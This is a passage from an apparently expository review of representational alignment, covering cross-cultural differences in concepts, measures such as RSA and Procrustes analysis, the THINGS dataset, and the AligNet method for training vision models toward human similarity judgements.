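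People notice little of this variation. When asked how many others would agree with an answer, they guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody shared. A user may therefore blame a model for a bad answer without suspecting that it interprets a word differently than they do.

### Whose categories do models reproduce?

Models learn mostly from text and images that particular groups of people produced. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers to a values survey resembled that country's answers. The study mainly concerned values, and there is less evidence about how models categorise things.

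Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models that answer questions about images. The models agreed with people 83% to 100% of the time on 111 colour chips with well-established English names. On a full set of 330 chips, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time. The study compared the models' answers with Berlin and Kay's eleven colour categories, so high scores show that the models know English colour words but can't show that those categories are universal.

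The researchers then asked the models about 957 colours in ten languages, 100 times per colour. The models all shared 21 terms in English, 22 in Chinese and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, which is plausible, since related languages should otherwise give similar results. But a term counts as shared only if every model uses it, so one model with poor French can shorten the French list. The counts therefore show that the models agree most in English and Chinese, but not that any one model uses only six French colour words or applies English boundaries when answering in French.

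A more direct test would use a boundary that differs between two languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If a model, when asked in Russian, put the boundary where Russian speakers do, it would have learned a Russian category even if English dominated its training. If its internal vectors for the two blues were also further apart when it was working in Russian, that would be evidence that the representation had changed as well as the words. The six models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for today's best models.

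### Concepts without an exact translation

A model might serve everyone if it could translate reliably between people's concepts. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that some concepts have no faithful translation. One of their examples is the Mandarin phrase *xīn kǔ le*, which might be translated as "worked hard" but can also express social rank and a sense of indebtedness.

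Hsieh and Lian represent a concept as a "usage cloud", the set of vectors that a multilingual model produces for a word or phrase in many different sentences. A faithful map between two clouds must carry the centre of one close to the centre of the other and preserve which uses are near one another. If no map does both within chosen tolerances, they call the two concepts "unalignable".

A word in one language can lack an exact equivalent in another for several reasons. One language may lack a distinction that the other requires, such as the levels of politeness marked by honorifics. A word may also have changed its meaning. The Mandarin word *qíng* now means "feeling", but in classical texts it mainly meant the true state of affairs, so no single English word fits both periods. In other cases, the concepts behind the two words belong to quite different parts of the model's representation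 space.

Hsieh and Lian's definition is narrower than the word "unalignable" suggests, because it requires the map to send each Mandarin use to a recorded use of the English phrase. Without that requirement, a map could shift all the Mandarin uses together until their centre matched the English one. This would preserve every distance between them, so both conditions would hold exactly. The argument therefore shows only that it may be impossible to find one English expression that works everywhere. A translator can still write "thank you" in one scene and "you must be exhausted" in another, or explain the phrase in a paragraph. The argument also doesn't rule out a single model that represents all the uses of both phrases.

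The evidence for the stronger claim is also indirect. One test had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate ten English sentences into each of 204 languages. Language family and the amount of available data each accounted for 41% of the variation in translation quality. These two factors overlap, so the result doesn't separate the effect of untranslatable concepts from that of scarce data.

Hsieh and Lian also studied Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, in nine models. The models' activations for Yami resembled those for related languages such as Filipino. However, a language's distance from Yami also correlated strongly (0.88) with how much online text that language has. Restricting part of the training to neurons that seemed specific to a language did not clearly improve translation more than restricting it to randomly chosen neurons. This experiment tested a whole language and one way of choosing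 neurons, so it does not show whether any particular concept resists translation. Hsieh and Lian call it a first test of their hypothesis.

The argument does expose a weakness in how people test models. If a benchmark accepts only one translation of *xīn kǔ le*, a model can score full marks while missing the differences between the phrase's uses. Hsieh and Lian recommend using several reference translations for different situations and accepting "no faithful gloss" as an answer.

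### Choosing whose concepts to use

One reply to the "whose concepts" objection is to aim for the similarity judgements that people share even when they name things differently. The containers are the strongest case for this, and the basic kinds of plants and animals also support it. The Himba and Berinmo results count against it for colour, because people's memory for colours followed their names for them. The reply is weaker still for politicians, because people within one country differ widely about them. Benchmarks usually average everyone's judgements, which can also hide such differences and produce something that resembles nobody's concept. The reply works only where researchers have checked that the groups agree, so it isn't a general answer.

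Models could also be aligned to several targets, perhaps one for each language or culture, but people who live in the same place do not necessarily share the same concepts. Atran, Medin and Ross studied three groups who use the same rainforest in Guatemala. The Itza' Maya describe animals and plants as affecting each other. Q'eqchi' Maya who moved there from the highlands think that plants help animals but animals do not affect plants. Spanish-speaking Ladino immigrants have a simpler model than the Itza', though some have moved closer to it by learning from Itza' experts. A fixed target for "Guatemala" or even "Maya" would misrepresent many of these people and would become outdated as they learned from one another.

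Some concepts also suit a purpose better than others. Conservation and development organisations ranked mahogany and tropical cedar, both valuable for export, as the forest's most important trees. Itza' men's rankings of what the forest spirits value were almost unrelated to the organisations' rankings, but they predicted how many other species each plant or animal interacts with. A developer building a model to help manage the forest would have a practical reason to include the Itza' concept of importance, even if most people don't share it.

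A third reply is to build a model that can switch between concepts. Zaslavsky and colleagues treat a language as a rule q(*w* | *m*) for turning mental representations into words. A model that keeps blue and green apart internally can apply the Himba rule and call both *burou*, or apply the English rule and give them different names. A model that merged the two colours internally could not recover the English distinction. This is a reason to prefer detailed internal representations, from which many people's categories can be read, to ones that match a single group's categories.

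Switching requires the model to work out which concept a speaker has in mind. Knowing the speaker's language and location helps, but Marti and colleagues found large differences among people who shared both. Speakers also overestimate how many others agree with them, so they may not think to explain what they mean. A model would sometimes have to ask what the speaker means, or show its interpretation so the speaker can correct it. Inferring people's beliefs along with their preferences, as Rane and colleagues propose, could also help.

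Knowing everyone's concept doesn't settle which one should govern a shared decision. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable, not a fruit, for import duty, following the ordinary meaning of the word over the botanical one. A model could represent both concepts perfectly and explain each to the people who use it, but a customs officer would still need a single answer, which a court could supply. When people disagree about what counts as "cruel" or "fair", a developer who picks one group's concept is making a political choice, even if the model represents every group's concept well.

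## How representational alignment is measured

Representational alignment is how well a model and people agree, across many comparisons, about which things are more alike. Researchers compare similarities because they cannot compare the representations directly. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, describes a photograph of a robin with 4,096 numbers in one of its last layers, and nobody can write down the corresponding numbers for a person. If people find a robin more like a penguin than like a bat, and the model's vector for the robin is also closer to the penguin's than to the bat's, the model and people agree on that comparison, whatever the individual numbers mean. The same measures can compare two models.

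### Turning judgements into a score

The simplest method is to have people rate how alike two things are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used similarity ratings of pairs of rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. Because *n* items form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, their 360 photographs made 64,620 pairs, most of which had only one or two human ratings. Raters also use scales differently. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the same ratings, it mostly used the low end of the scale.

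The odd-one-out task needs no scale. Picking the least similar of three items amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Researchers often give each item *i* a vector *x*ᵢ and define the similarity of two items as *S*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ. The probability that someone pairs *i* with *j* and leaves out *k* is then

P(*i*, *j*) = e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (e^(*S*ᵢⱼ) + e^(*S*ᵢₖ) + e^(*S*ⱼₖ)).

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares whole tables of similarities. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair in each system and then correlates the two lists. Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. With *m* pairs and no ties, it is

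ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. Here is an invented example with four objects:

| Pair | Human similarity | Model similarity | Human rank | Model rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, penguin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Robin, bat | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Robin, aeroplane | 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Penguin, bat | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
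| Penguin, aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bat, aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. Despite this correlation, the model puts the robin closer to the aeroplane than to the penguin. It does much worse on the odd-one-out task. Of the four possible sets of three objects, it gives the human answer only for the set of robin, bat and aeroplane. In the other three it always leaves out the penguin, which people never do. With so few objects, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be luck. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the model's objects, four give a correlation at least this high.

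RSA takes the model's similarities as they are. Other methods first fit a map from the model's space to the human one. Procrustes analysis usually rotates, shifts and rescales the model's points *x*ᵢ as a whole until they lie as close as possible to the human points *h*ᵢ. If *T* is the best such map and *h̄* is the average human point, the score is

*R*² = 1 − Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *T*(*x*ᵢ)‖² / Σ‖*h*ᵢ − *h̄*‖².

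This map keeps the relative distances between the model's points. Ridge regression is more flexible. It predicts each human measurement *y* as a weighted sum of the model's activations *X*, choosing the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + α‖*w*‖².

The second term discourages large weights. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used this method to predict the brain activity of 17 people as they thought about 180 concepts. The predictions from 15 models were better in brain areas that responded consistently to a concept, whether it appeared in a sentence, a picture or a cloud of related words.

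Ridge regression can give some activations large weights and others weights near zero, so it mainly tests whether information can be read out of the activations. RSA and the form of Procrustes analysis described above come closer to testing whether two representations match.

Scores should also be compared with a noise ceiling, the highest score a model could get given that people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. If seven people in ten leave out the bat, a model that always leaves it out matches 70% of their answers, and no model with a fixed answer can do better. For RSA, researchers estimate a lower bound on this ceiling by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's, as *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* does for brain scans. Including the person's own table in the average gives an upper bound.

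### THINGS and its dimensions

Most of the recent comparisons use THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object with more than 26,000 photographs. Each kind can be pictured and has a name in American English. According to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, the kinds correspond to basic-level categories, such as dog, car and spaghetti.

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.70 million odd-one-out answers for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. These answers cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three of these objects. The researchers then fitted a vector to each object with the odd-one-out formula above. They allowed no negative entries and pushed most entries to zero, so each object is described by a few properties that cannot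 cancel one another out.

The fitted vectors have 66 dimensions, and people can name most of these dimensions, for example "animal-related" or "colourful". The vectors predict 64% of the answers left out of the fitting, and the noise ceiling is about 68%.

The number of dimensions depends partly on the amount of data and the algorithm, so 66 is not a count of human concepts. An earlier set of 1.46 million answers produced 49 dimensions, and some of the 66 came from splitting these, for instance into "green" and "plant-related". In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) obtained 68 from the same 4.7 million answers with a different algorithm.

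### Which dimensions do models share with people?

Mahner and colleagues treated VGG-16 as a participant in an odd-one-out task. They generated 20 million answers from its activations and derived 70 dimensions from them. The human and model similarity tables correlated at 0.55.

Two raters then classified the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Most human dimensions described what a thing is, while the network's more often described how it looks, such as its roundness, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, a model trained to link pictures with captions.

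Even dimensions that seemed to correspond differed in detail. The human "animal" dimension was high for animals in general. Its closest counterpart in VGG-16 was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. Many of the network's odd-one-out answers also matched people's but depended on different dimensions, and a similarity score alone would not have revealed either difference.

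In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two chatbots the same 4.7 million questions. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a short description of each object and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number for humans, and report that people and both models shared 38 of them.

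That figure depends on a lenient criterion, which counts two dimensions as shared if their correlation is above 0.2. At a correlation of 0.2, one dimension explains only 4% of the variation in the other. Raising the threshold to 0.4 leaves 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's with a human counterpart.

People had dimensions for white, red and black, which both models lacked, while the models had narrower dimensions for things like vegetables, headwear and livestock. ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising, since its descriptions covered the kind of object in general and left out the colours in the photograph. That explanation fits Gemini less well. Both models are several generations old.

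Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about human concepts from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that training only on text prediction gives models representations that predict people's judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models reproduced human ratings of features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not of those that do. Both findings can be true, because a model may place a rose correctly among other flowers without capturing how people rate its smell.

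Agreement between models and people also varies with the material. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang reached 0.55 to 0.75 in the better of two experiments, which was still below the agreement among people.

### Which design choices predict human-likeness?

Studdiford and colleagues asked each of 77 open models about 35,000 times which of two objects is more like a third. They built a map of each model from its answers and compared it with the human THINGS map using the Procrustes score.

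Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a high score. Wider layers and a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also predicted higher scores. Larger models scored higher on average (correlation 0.45), but size explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for the other design choices. Models trained on images as well as text did no better than text-only ones, and slightly worse after the same adjustment, though the study included few of them. Instruction tuning also predicted human-likeness in a repeat of the study with 213 emotion words.

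*Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a vision model's training data and objective affected its alignment with humans a good deal, while its size and architecture had almost no effect.

Instruction tuning may improve a model's results partly by making it better at taking the test. A model that has not learned to follow requests may answer erratically, and erratic answers produce a poor map even if the model's vectors group objects as people do. Studdiford and colleagues used only the models' answers, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from better concepts rather than better test-taking. Comparing activations before and after tuning would help.

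More capable models do not always make more human-like judgements. GPT-5.4 scored lower on alignment than some open models that were much weaker on standard benchmarks, while FastText, a far smaller model that gives each word a fixed vector, did notably well. Across the open models, alignment correlated at 0.74 with scores on a broad test of difficult tasks, but at only 0.36 with scores on a test of multi-step reasoning.

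Sanders and colleagues compared human and model ratings of the rock photographs on individual dimensions and found close agreement. They converted each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched it to fit the human one. GPT-4o's dimensions correlated with the human ones at about 0.9 for lightness, grain size and shininess, but at only 0.32 for red versus green hue.

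Sanders and colleagues next used these spaces in an exemplar model to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 gave better predictions than the space built from human ratings. They suggest that the two language models capture a "denoised" version of human perception. That is plausible, but the language models' advantage partly reflects how few human ratings there were per pair. With ten ratings for every pair, the human space might have given better predictions than theirs.

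### Similar tables from different features

A high score in representational similarity analysis means that two systems rank the similarities among the tested items in much the same way, but the systems may still rely on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* by building networks that scored as similar despite relying on different features.

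Researchers trained one network to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained a second on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. They placed the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the first network. The second network learned to use only the pixel, and its accuracy fell to near chance when the pixel was missing. But on photographs with the pixel, its representational similarity analysis (RSA) score with the first network was about as high as the score between two networks trained on unaltered photographs.

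In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to a simple hierarchy, with living things near one another and faces near other faces, instead of copying the target similarities into the pictures. The resulting network agreed with human brain activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. Many features could follow such a hierarchy by accident. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a model that uses only one of these features may produce much the same table as a person who uses another.

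A defender of these measures can reply that representation consists of similarity structure. On this view, which philosophers call holism, a concept gets its content from its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same similarity structure represent things alike by definition. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the more modest point that the inventors of these measures never meant them to show a shared mechanism. Dujmović and colleagues likewise criticize the inferences people draw from RSA, not the method itself.

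The modest reply is right, but it doesn't establish that a model will share human concepts in new situations. The model that recognised wolves by snow could have had a similarity table that closely matched the human one for its test photographs. Changing the photographs can expose such shortcuts, as when the pixel network's score collapsed on photographs without the pixel. A shorter version of that work, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), recommends altering images in ways that separate rival explanations. For the wolf model, this would mean including photographs of wolves on grass.

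Low similarity scores can also mislead. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show that codes that work equally well can produce different similarity tables. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes pairs of networks that computed the same complex function on different inputs. Under RSA, each network scored as more similar to a network computing simple functions than to its partner.

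### Which items, and in what context?

In the four-object example, leaving out the penguin raises the rank correlation from 0.6 to 1, even though neither the model nor the people have changed. A broad set of items can likewise produce a high score just because the model and the people both separate animals from vehicles, even if they disagree about which animals are alike.

Researchers who defend these measures treat the items as a sample and estimate how much the score would vary with another. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, do this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the items and people in the data. Drawing both at once counts the measurement noise three times, so they correct the estimated variance to

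2(σ²ₚ + σ²ᵢ) − σ²ₚᵢ,

where the three terms are the variances from redrawing people, items and both.

Studdiford and colleagues also found that their 128 objects gave almost the same results as the full THINGS set of 1,854. These checks answer the objection for other everyday objects, but not for concepts such as "fair" and "cruel", which THINGS does not include.

A related difficulty is that similarity judgements depend on context. In the example, people pair the robin with the bat when the third item is an aeroplane, but with the penguin when a penguin replaces the aeroplane. Averaging over many third items gives a general-purpose measure of similarity. Hebart and colleagues point out that researchers can also study one context by restricting the third item, for instance to animals. Neither approach covers goals, such as deciding what to rescue from a fire, so a test would have to state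 the goal.

### How much a fitted map can hide

A model can group robins with bats even though "bird" can be read from its vectors. A map fitted to human answers may then group the birds together. If a study reports only the score after fitting, readers can't tell this model from one that grouped the birds together before fitting.

A linear map from a model's activations can fit any set of target positions if the activations have enough dimensions. The VGG-16 layer that Mahner and colleagues used has 4,096 activations, and THINGS has 1,854 objects. Unless the objects' activation vectors are linearly dependent, some linear map sends them exactly to the human positions, or to random ones. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine very different vision networks with human brain activity and found that all of them predicted it well after training and fitting. Malhotra and Bowers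 (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, conclude from a controlled experiment that good predictions of brain activity are not a good measure of alignment.

The standard reply is to test a fitted map on people and items not used to fit it, as Schütt and colleagues do. A map that had only memorised the human positions would fail this test. But the map can still reweight the model's representation, so a model that groups robins with bats would pass if "bird" were also readable from its vectors for new animals.

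Defenders can add that comparing representations without fitting a map can miss similarities. Suppose two people both judge animals by size and by biology, but one gives size more weight. Their tables may have a low correlation although they use the same dimensions. Sanders and colleagues make this argument for comparing dimensions. In their study, GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when they gave its space ten dimensions instead of eight. They suggest that the model may have spread information about hue over the extra dimensions, but those dimensions also gave the map more freedom to fit.

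*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical defence of linear mapping. It proves that when networks solve a hard enough task with minimal resources, a good linear map between them implies that their individual axes also correspond closely, although their RSA score can still be low. In some cases, a good fit may therefore show more than that one system's representations can be read from the other's, but it is unknown whether people and chatbots meet the theorem's conditions.

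### Averages that resemble nobody

Suppose half of a group judges similarity by biology, rating robin and penguin 0.9 and robin and bat 0.1. The other half judges by flight and gives the reverse ratings. Both pairs average 0.5, so a model that matches the average ratings perfectly represents a robin as equally similar to a penguin and a bat, even though nobody in the group rated the two pairs equally.

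In THINGS, the noise ceiling is about 68% for predicting one person's answers from another's, but about 86% for predicting a person's answers from their own earlier answers to the same questions. The higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because people saw each repeated question after only 16 to 20 others and might have remembered their answer. Even so, a model could reach the usual 68% ceiling and still miss much of what is consistent in each person's judgements.

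One common remedy, described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, is to correlate the model's table with each person's table separately and then average the correlations. This shows more clearly how much people vary, but the model that reproduces the group's average table still gets the highest possible score. In the example, that is again the model nobody agrees with. Hebart and colleagues suggest fitting separate models to individuals, which addresses the problem but requires far more answers per person.

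The objection is weaker for broad distinctions. Almost everyone judges dogs to be more similar to cats than to ships, so averaging people's answers mainly removes careless ones.

### Models that researchers can only question

Companies do not publish the activations of GPT-5.4 or Gemini, so outside researchers have to rely on the models' answers. As with typicality, those answers may be more human-like than the distances between the models' vectors.

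Du and colleagues checked how well answers reflect activation vectors in two open models. For 48 objects, they correlated a similarity table built from each model's answers with one built from its vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human judgements, compared with 0.42 for its vectors. Those vectors came only from the part of the model that processes images, so the rest of the model may account for some of the gap.

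Defenders of using a model's answers point out that psychologists also learn about people by asking them questions. Studdiford and colleagues add that nobody knows which layer of a given model to compare with human judgements, so it is fairer to give people and models the same kind of test. That is a good reason to use answers to study how a model will behave toward a user. But monitoring a model by detecting the concept "bird" in its activations requires evidence from the activations themselves. For a closed model, only the company that runs it can collect that evidence.

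## Training models toward human similarity judgements

When a model's similarity scores differ from people's similarity judgements, a developer can train the model until the two agree. This training may or may not improve the model's performance on other tasks.

Fine-tuning a vision model (continuing its training) on the odd-one-out answers in THINGS is the obvious method, but those millions of answers concern pictures of only 1,854 objects. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful models quickly overfit to so few pictures and lose many of their earlier skills.

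### How AligNet works

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) get around the shortage of pictures with a method called AligNet. They fit a teacher model to human answers, use it to label millions of new triplets, and train student models on those labels.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers keep the model fixed and adjust only its vectors, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the adjusted similarities predict people's choices. They fit to estimated choice probabilities instead of single choices, so the teacher also learns which triplets people find hard. A penalty keeps *W* close to a uniform rescaling, which would leave each picture's nearest neighbours unchanged. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*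 (2025) notes that naive adjustments without such a safeguard make a model worse at other tasks. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%, against a noise ceiling of 67%.

The researchers then used the teacher's vectors to sort more than a million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher assigned a probability to each of the three possible pairs. Students trained on randomly drawn triplets did clearly worse.

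In the last step, called distillation, a student adjusts its own weights until its probabilities *q* resemble the teacher's probabilities *p*. Training minimises

*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

which is zero when the two agree. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people leave out the starfish, but most vision models leave out the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. If the student gives the fox and cat 0.2, the fox and starfish 0.6, and the cat and starfish 0.2, then *D* is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. Training reduces *D* by moving the fox and the cat closer together. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their starting values to preserve what it already knows.

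The students' vectors changed in line with the human hierarchy. Pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, and pictures from different superordinate categories moved apart. In one image classifier, lizards had been close to plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background, but after training they were close to other animals.

### How a model can agree with people more than they agree with one another

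To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out answers, called Levels, from 473 people fluent in English. Some triplets show three different categories (coarse), some show three pictures from one category (fine), and some show two pictures from one category and one from another (class boundary). Five people judged each triplet, and a model scores a point when it gives the most common answer. These are the ranges for seven student models:

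| Triplets | Original models | Trained with an unadjusted teacher | Trained with AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

The article's text gives 36% as the lowest original score on coarse triplets, but a table in the preprint's supplement lists one model at 35%. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 chatbot that accepts images, on the questions. It scored 61% on coarse triplets, lower than every AligNet student.

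The students' coarse scores are higher than the agreement among people because a model is scored against the whole group's majority answer, while each person is scored against the majority of the others. Suppose three of five people leave out the starfish, one leaves out the fox and one leaves out the cat. A model that leaves out the starfish scores 100%. The researchers compare each person with the majority of the other four, so the three who chose the starfish match and the other two don't, and human agreement is 60%. A model can therefore beat the human figure by predicting the group's answer better than a typical member does. This means that the 62% agreement among people is not a ceiling for the models, and a score of 69% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

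After AligNet training, the models' uncertainty also partly reflected how hard people found each choice. For coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

### Do the aligned models perform better?

Muttenthaler and colleagues next tested the models on ordinary vision tasks. In one-shot classification, a model gets one labelled example of each category and then classifies new pictures. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. DINOv2's accuracy on pictures of pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

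All the models also improved on BREEDS, which tests whether a model that learned "dog" from some breeds recognises other breeds as dogs. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify but people classify more accurately.

Human judgements account for only part of the gains. In a control experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on labels from a teacher that had not been adjusted to human answers. These students had nearly the same one-shot accuracy as the AligNet students, and the researchers attribute the gains "in large part" to the teacher model and the distillation method. The adjusted teacher produced better students in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but consistent advantage. The figure of 32 out of 40 therefore shows that the whole procedure works, but it overstates what the human answers added.

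The evidence that the human answers helped is somewhat stronger on BREEDS. SigLIP-So400m improved when the researchers trained it on labels from its own adjusted version. On one of the four tests, some student models outperformed it, which would be unlikely if they had merely copied a stronger model. However, retraining a model on its own outputs can sometimes help even without new information, so the human answers may not explain the whole gain.

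Fine-tuning directly on THINGS confirmed the problem that Lampinen and Greff describe. In almost all cases, it reduced one-shot accuracy on ImageNet below the original model's. The fine-tuned models also matched human answers on THINGS less well than AligNet did.

Models that started out stronger generally improved less. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger version of SigLIP, still improved on most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but its performance on altered versions of ImageNet barely changed or got worse. The original SigLIP models became slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy photographs and artistic renditions. The study is therefore less informative for developers whose models are already much better than these.

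Other researchers have trained models on finer visual judgements, which reflect layout and camera position as well as the kind of object. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, found that this training improved performance on many tasks other than naming categories, including counting objects, outlining them and finding other pictures of the same object.

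### What misalignment costs a learner

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) had earlier given a theoretical reason to expect such benefits. It compares a badly aligned learner to a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. The alchemist knows the same materials but groups them differently, so he learns little from the experiment.

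Mathematically, they treat teaching as communication over a noisy channel. Suppose a person teaches a model about an unfamiliar animal by answering questions such as "Is it more like a robin than a bat?" Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If the model's similarity judgements disagree with the person's on a share *e* of comparisons, the model in effect receives a flipped answer with probability *e*.

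To undo the damage, the model would need to know which answers were flipped. That information amounts, per answer, to

H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits. Only 1 − H(*e*) bits of each answer are left to describe the animal, so the number of answers needed grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − H(*e*)). When *e* is 0.1, for example, H(*e*) is about 0.47 and the factor is 1/0.53, or about 1.9.

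| Share of comparisons flipped (*e*) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers needed, relative to no flips | 1 | 1.9 | 8.4 | No number is enough | 8.4 | 1.9 |

The amount of data needed falls again once the share of flipped answers passes 0.5, because a learner that knows most answers are flipped can reverse them all. Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict a U-shaped curve, in which models with very high or very low agreement with humans learn well from few examples and models in between learn badly. They also apply the prediction to ordinary training labels, because a label can be converted into a set of comparisons.

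The formula assumes that disagreements are random, but real ones follow patterns. A learner that can reweight its features may correct a consistent error from a few examples, and the formula would then overstate the harm from disagreement.

It also uses one value of *e* for all comparisons. Before AligNet training, ViT-L, a large image classifier, gave the majority's answer on 35% of the coarse triplets in Levels, where guessing would give 33%, but on 94% of the class-boundary triplets. Recognising a new category from a few photographs probably depends more on class-boundary comparisons than on coarse ones, such as whether a lizard is more like a fern or a truck. A model can therefore agree poorly with people overall and still learn categories quickly.

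### Does the theory explain the U-shape?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested their prediction on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned 100 categories when given 1 to 80 examples of each, and how well it handled unusual pictures. They then compared the five models most aligned with people, the five least aligned and the five closest to the average.

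The results did form a U-shaped curve. When the researchers ranked models by agreement with human similarity judgements, the most aligned group classified 45% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, the middle group 18% and the least aligned group 30%. Performance at learning from few examples followed the same pattern.

But the theory predicts that low alignment helps only models that agree with people on fewer than half of the comparisons, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths report no such model. Their test for the U-shape used each model's squared distance from the average alignment of the 491 models, not from chance, so it would detect a U centred on that average even if every model agreed with people more often than chance. An appendix describes some weaker models as having alignment near 0.5, but this may well be a correlation, for which chance is 0.

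Other measurements also suggest that the lowest-scoring real models perform at about chance. The lowest score that Muttenthaler and colleagues report for an original model on THINGS is 34.8%, barely better than guessing. BEiT-large, one of the 491 models, scored 36% to 37% on the odd-one-out task in the study by Dorszewski and colleagues. If no model is below chance, the theory predicts that the least aligned models will learn worst. But they did better than the middle group, so the theory does not explain the left side of the U.

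A more likely explanation is that some powerful networks organise pictures very differently from people. Accuracy on ImageNet also had a weak U-shaped relationship with alignment, so the models in the middle group may have been weaker in general. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that the pattern in few-shot learning remained after they corrected for ImageNet accuracy, but this correction can't remove every difference in training data and design. Each group also had only five models, so a single family of networks could have a large influence on the results.

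The researchers conclude that human alignment is often sufficient but not necessary for learning efficiently and handling unusual pictures. The strong models with low alignment show that it isn't necessary, but the evidence that it is often sufficient is weaker. After correction for ImageNet accuracy, alignment correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, and a correlation can't show that alignment caused the higher accuracy. AligNet is better evidence of causation because it involves changing a model's alignment and then measuring the result.

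### When human-likeness does not help

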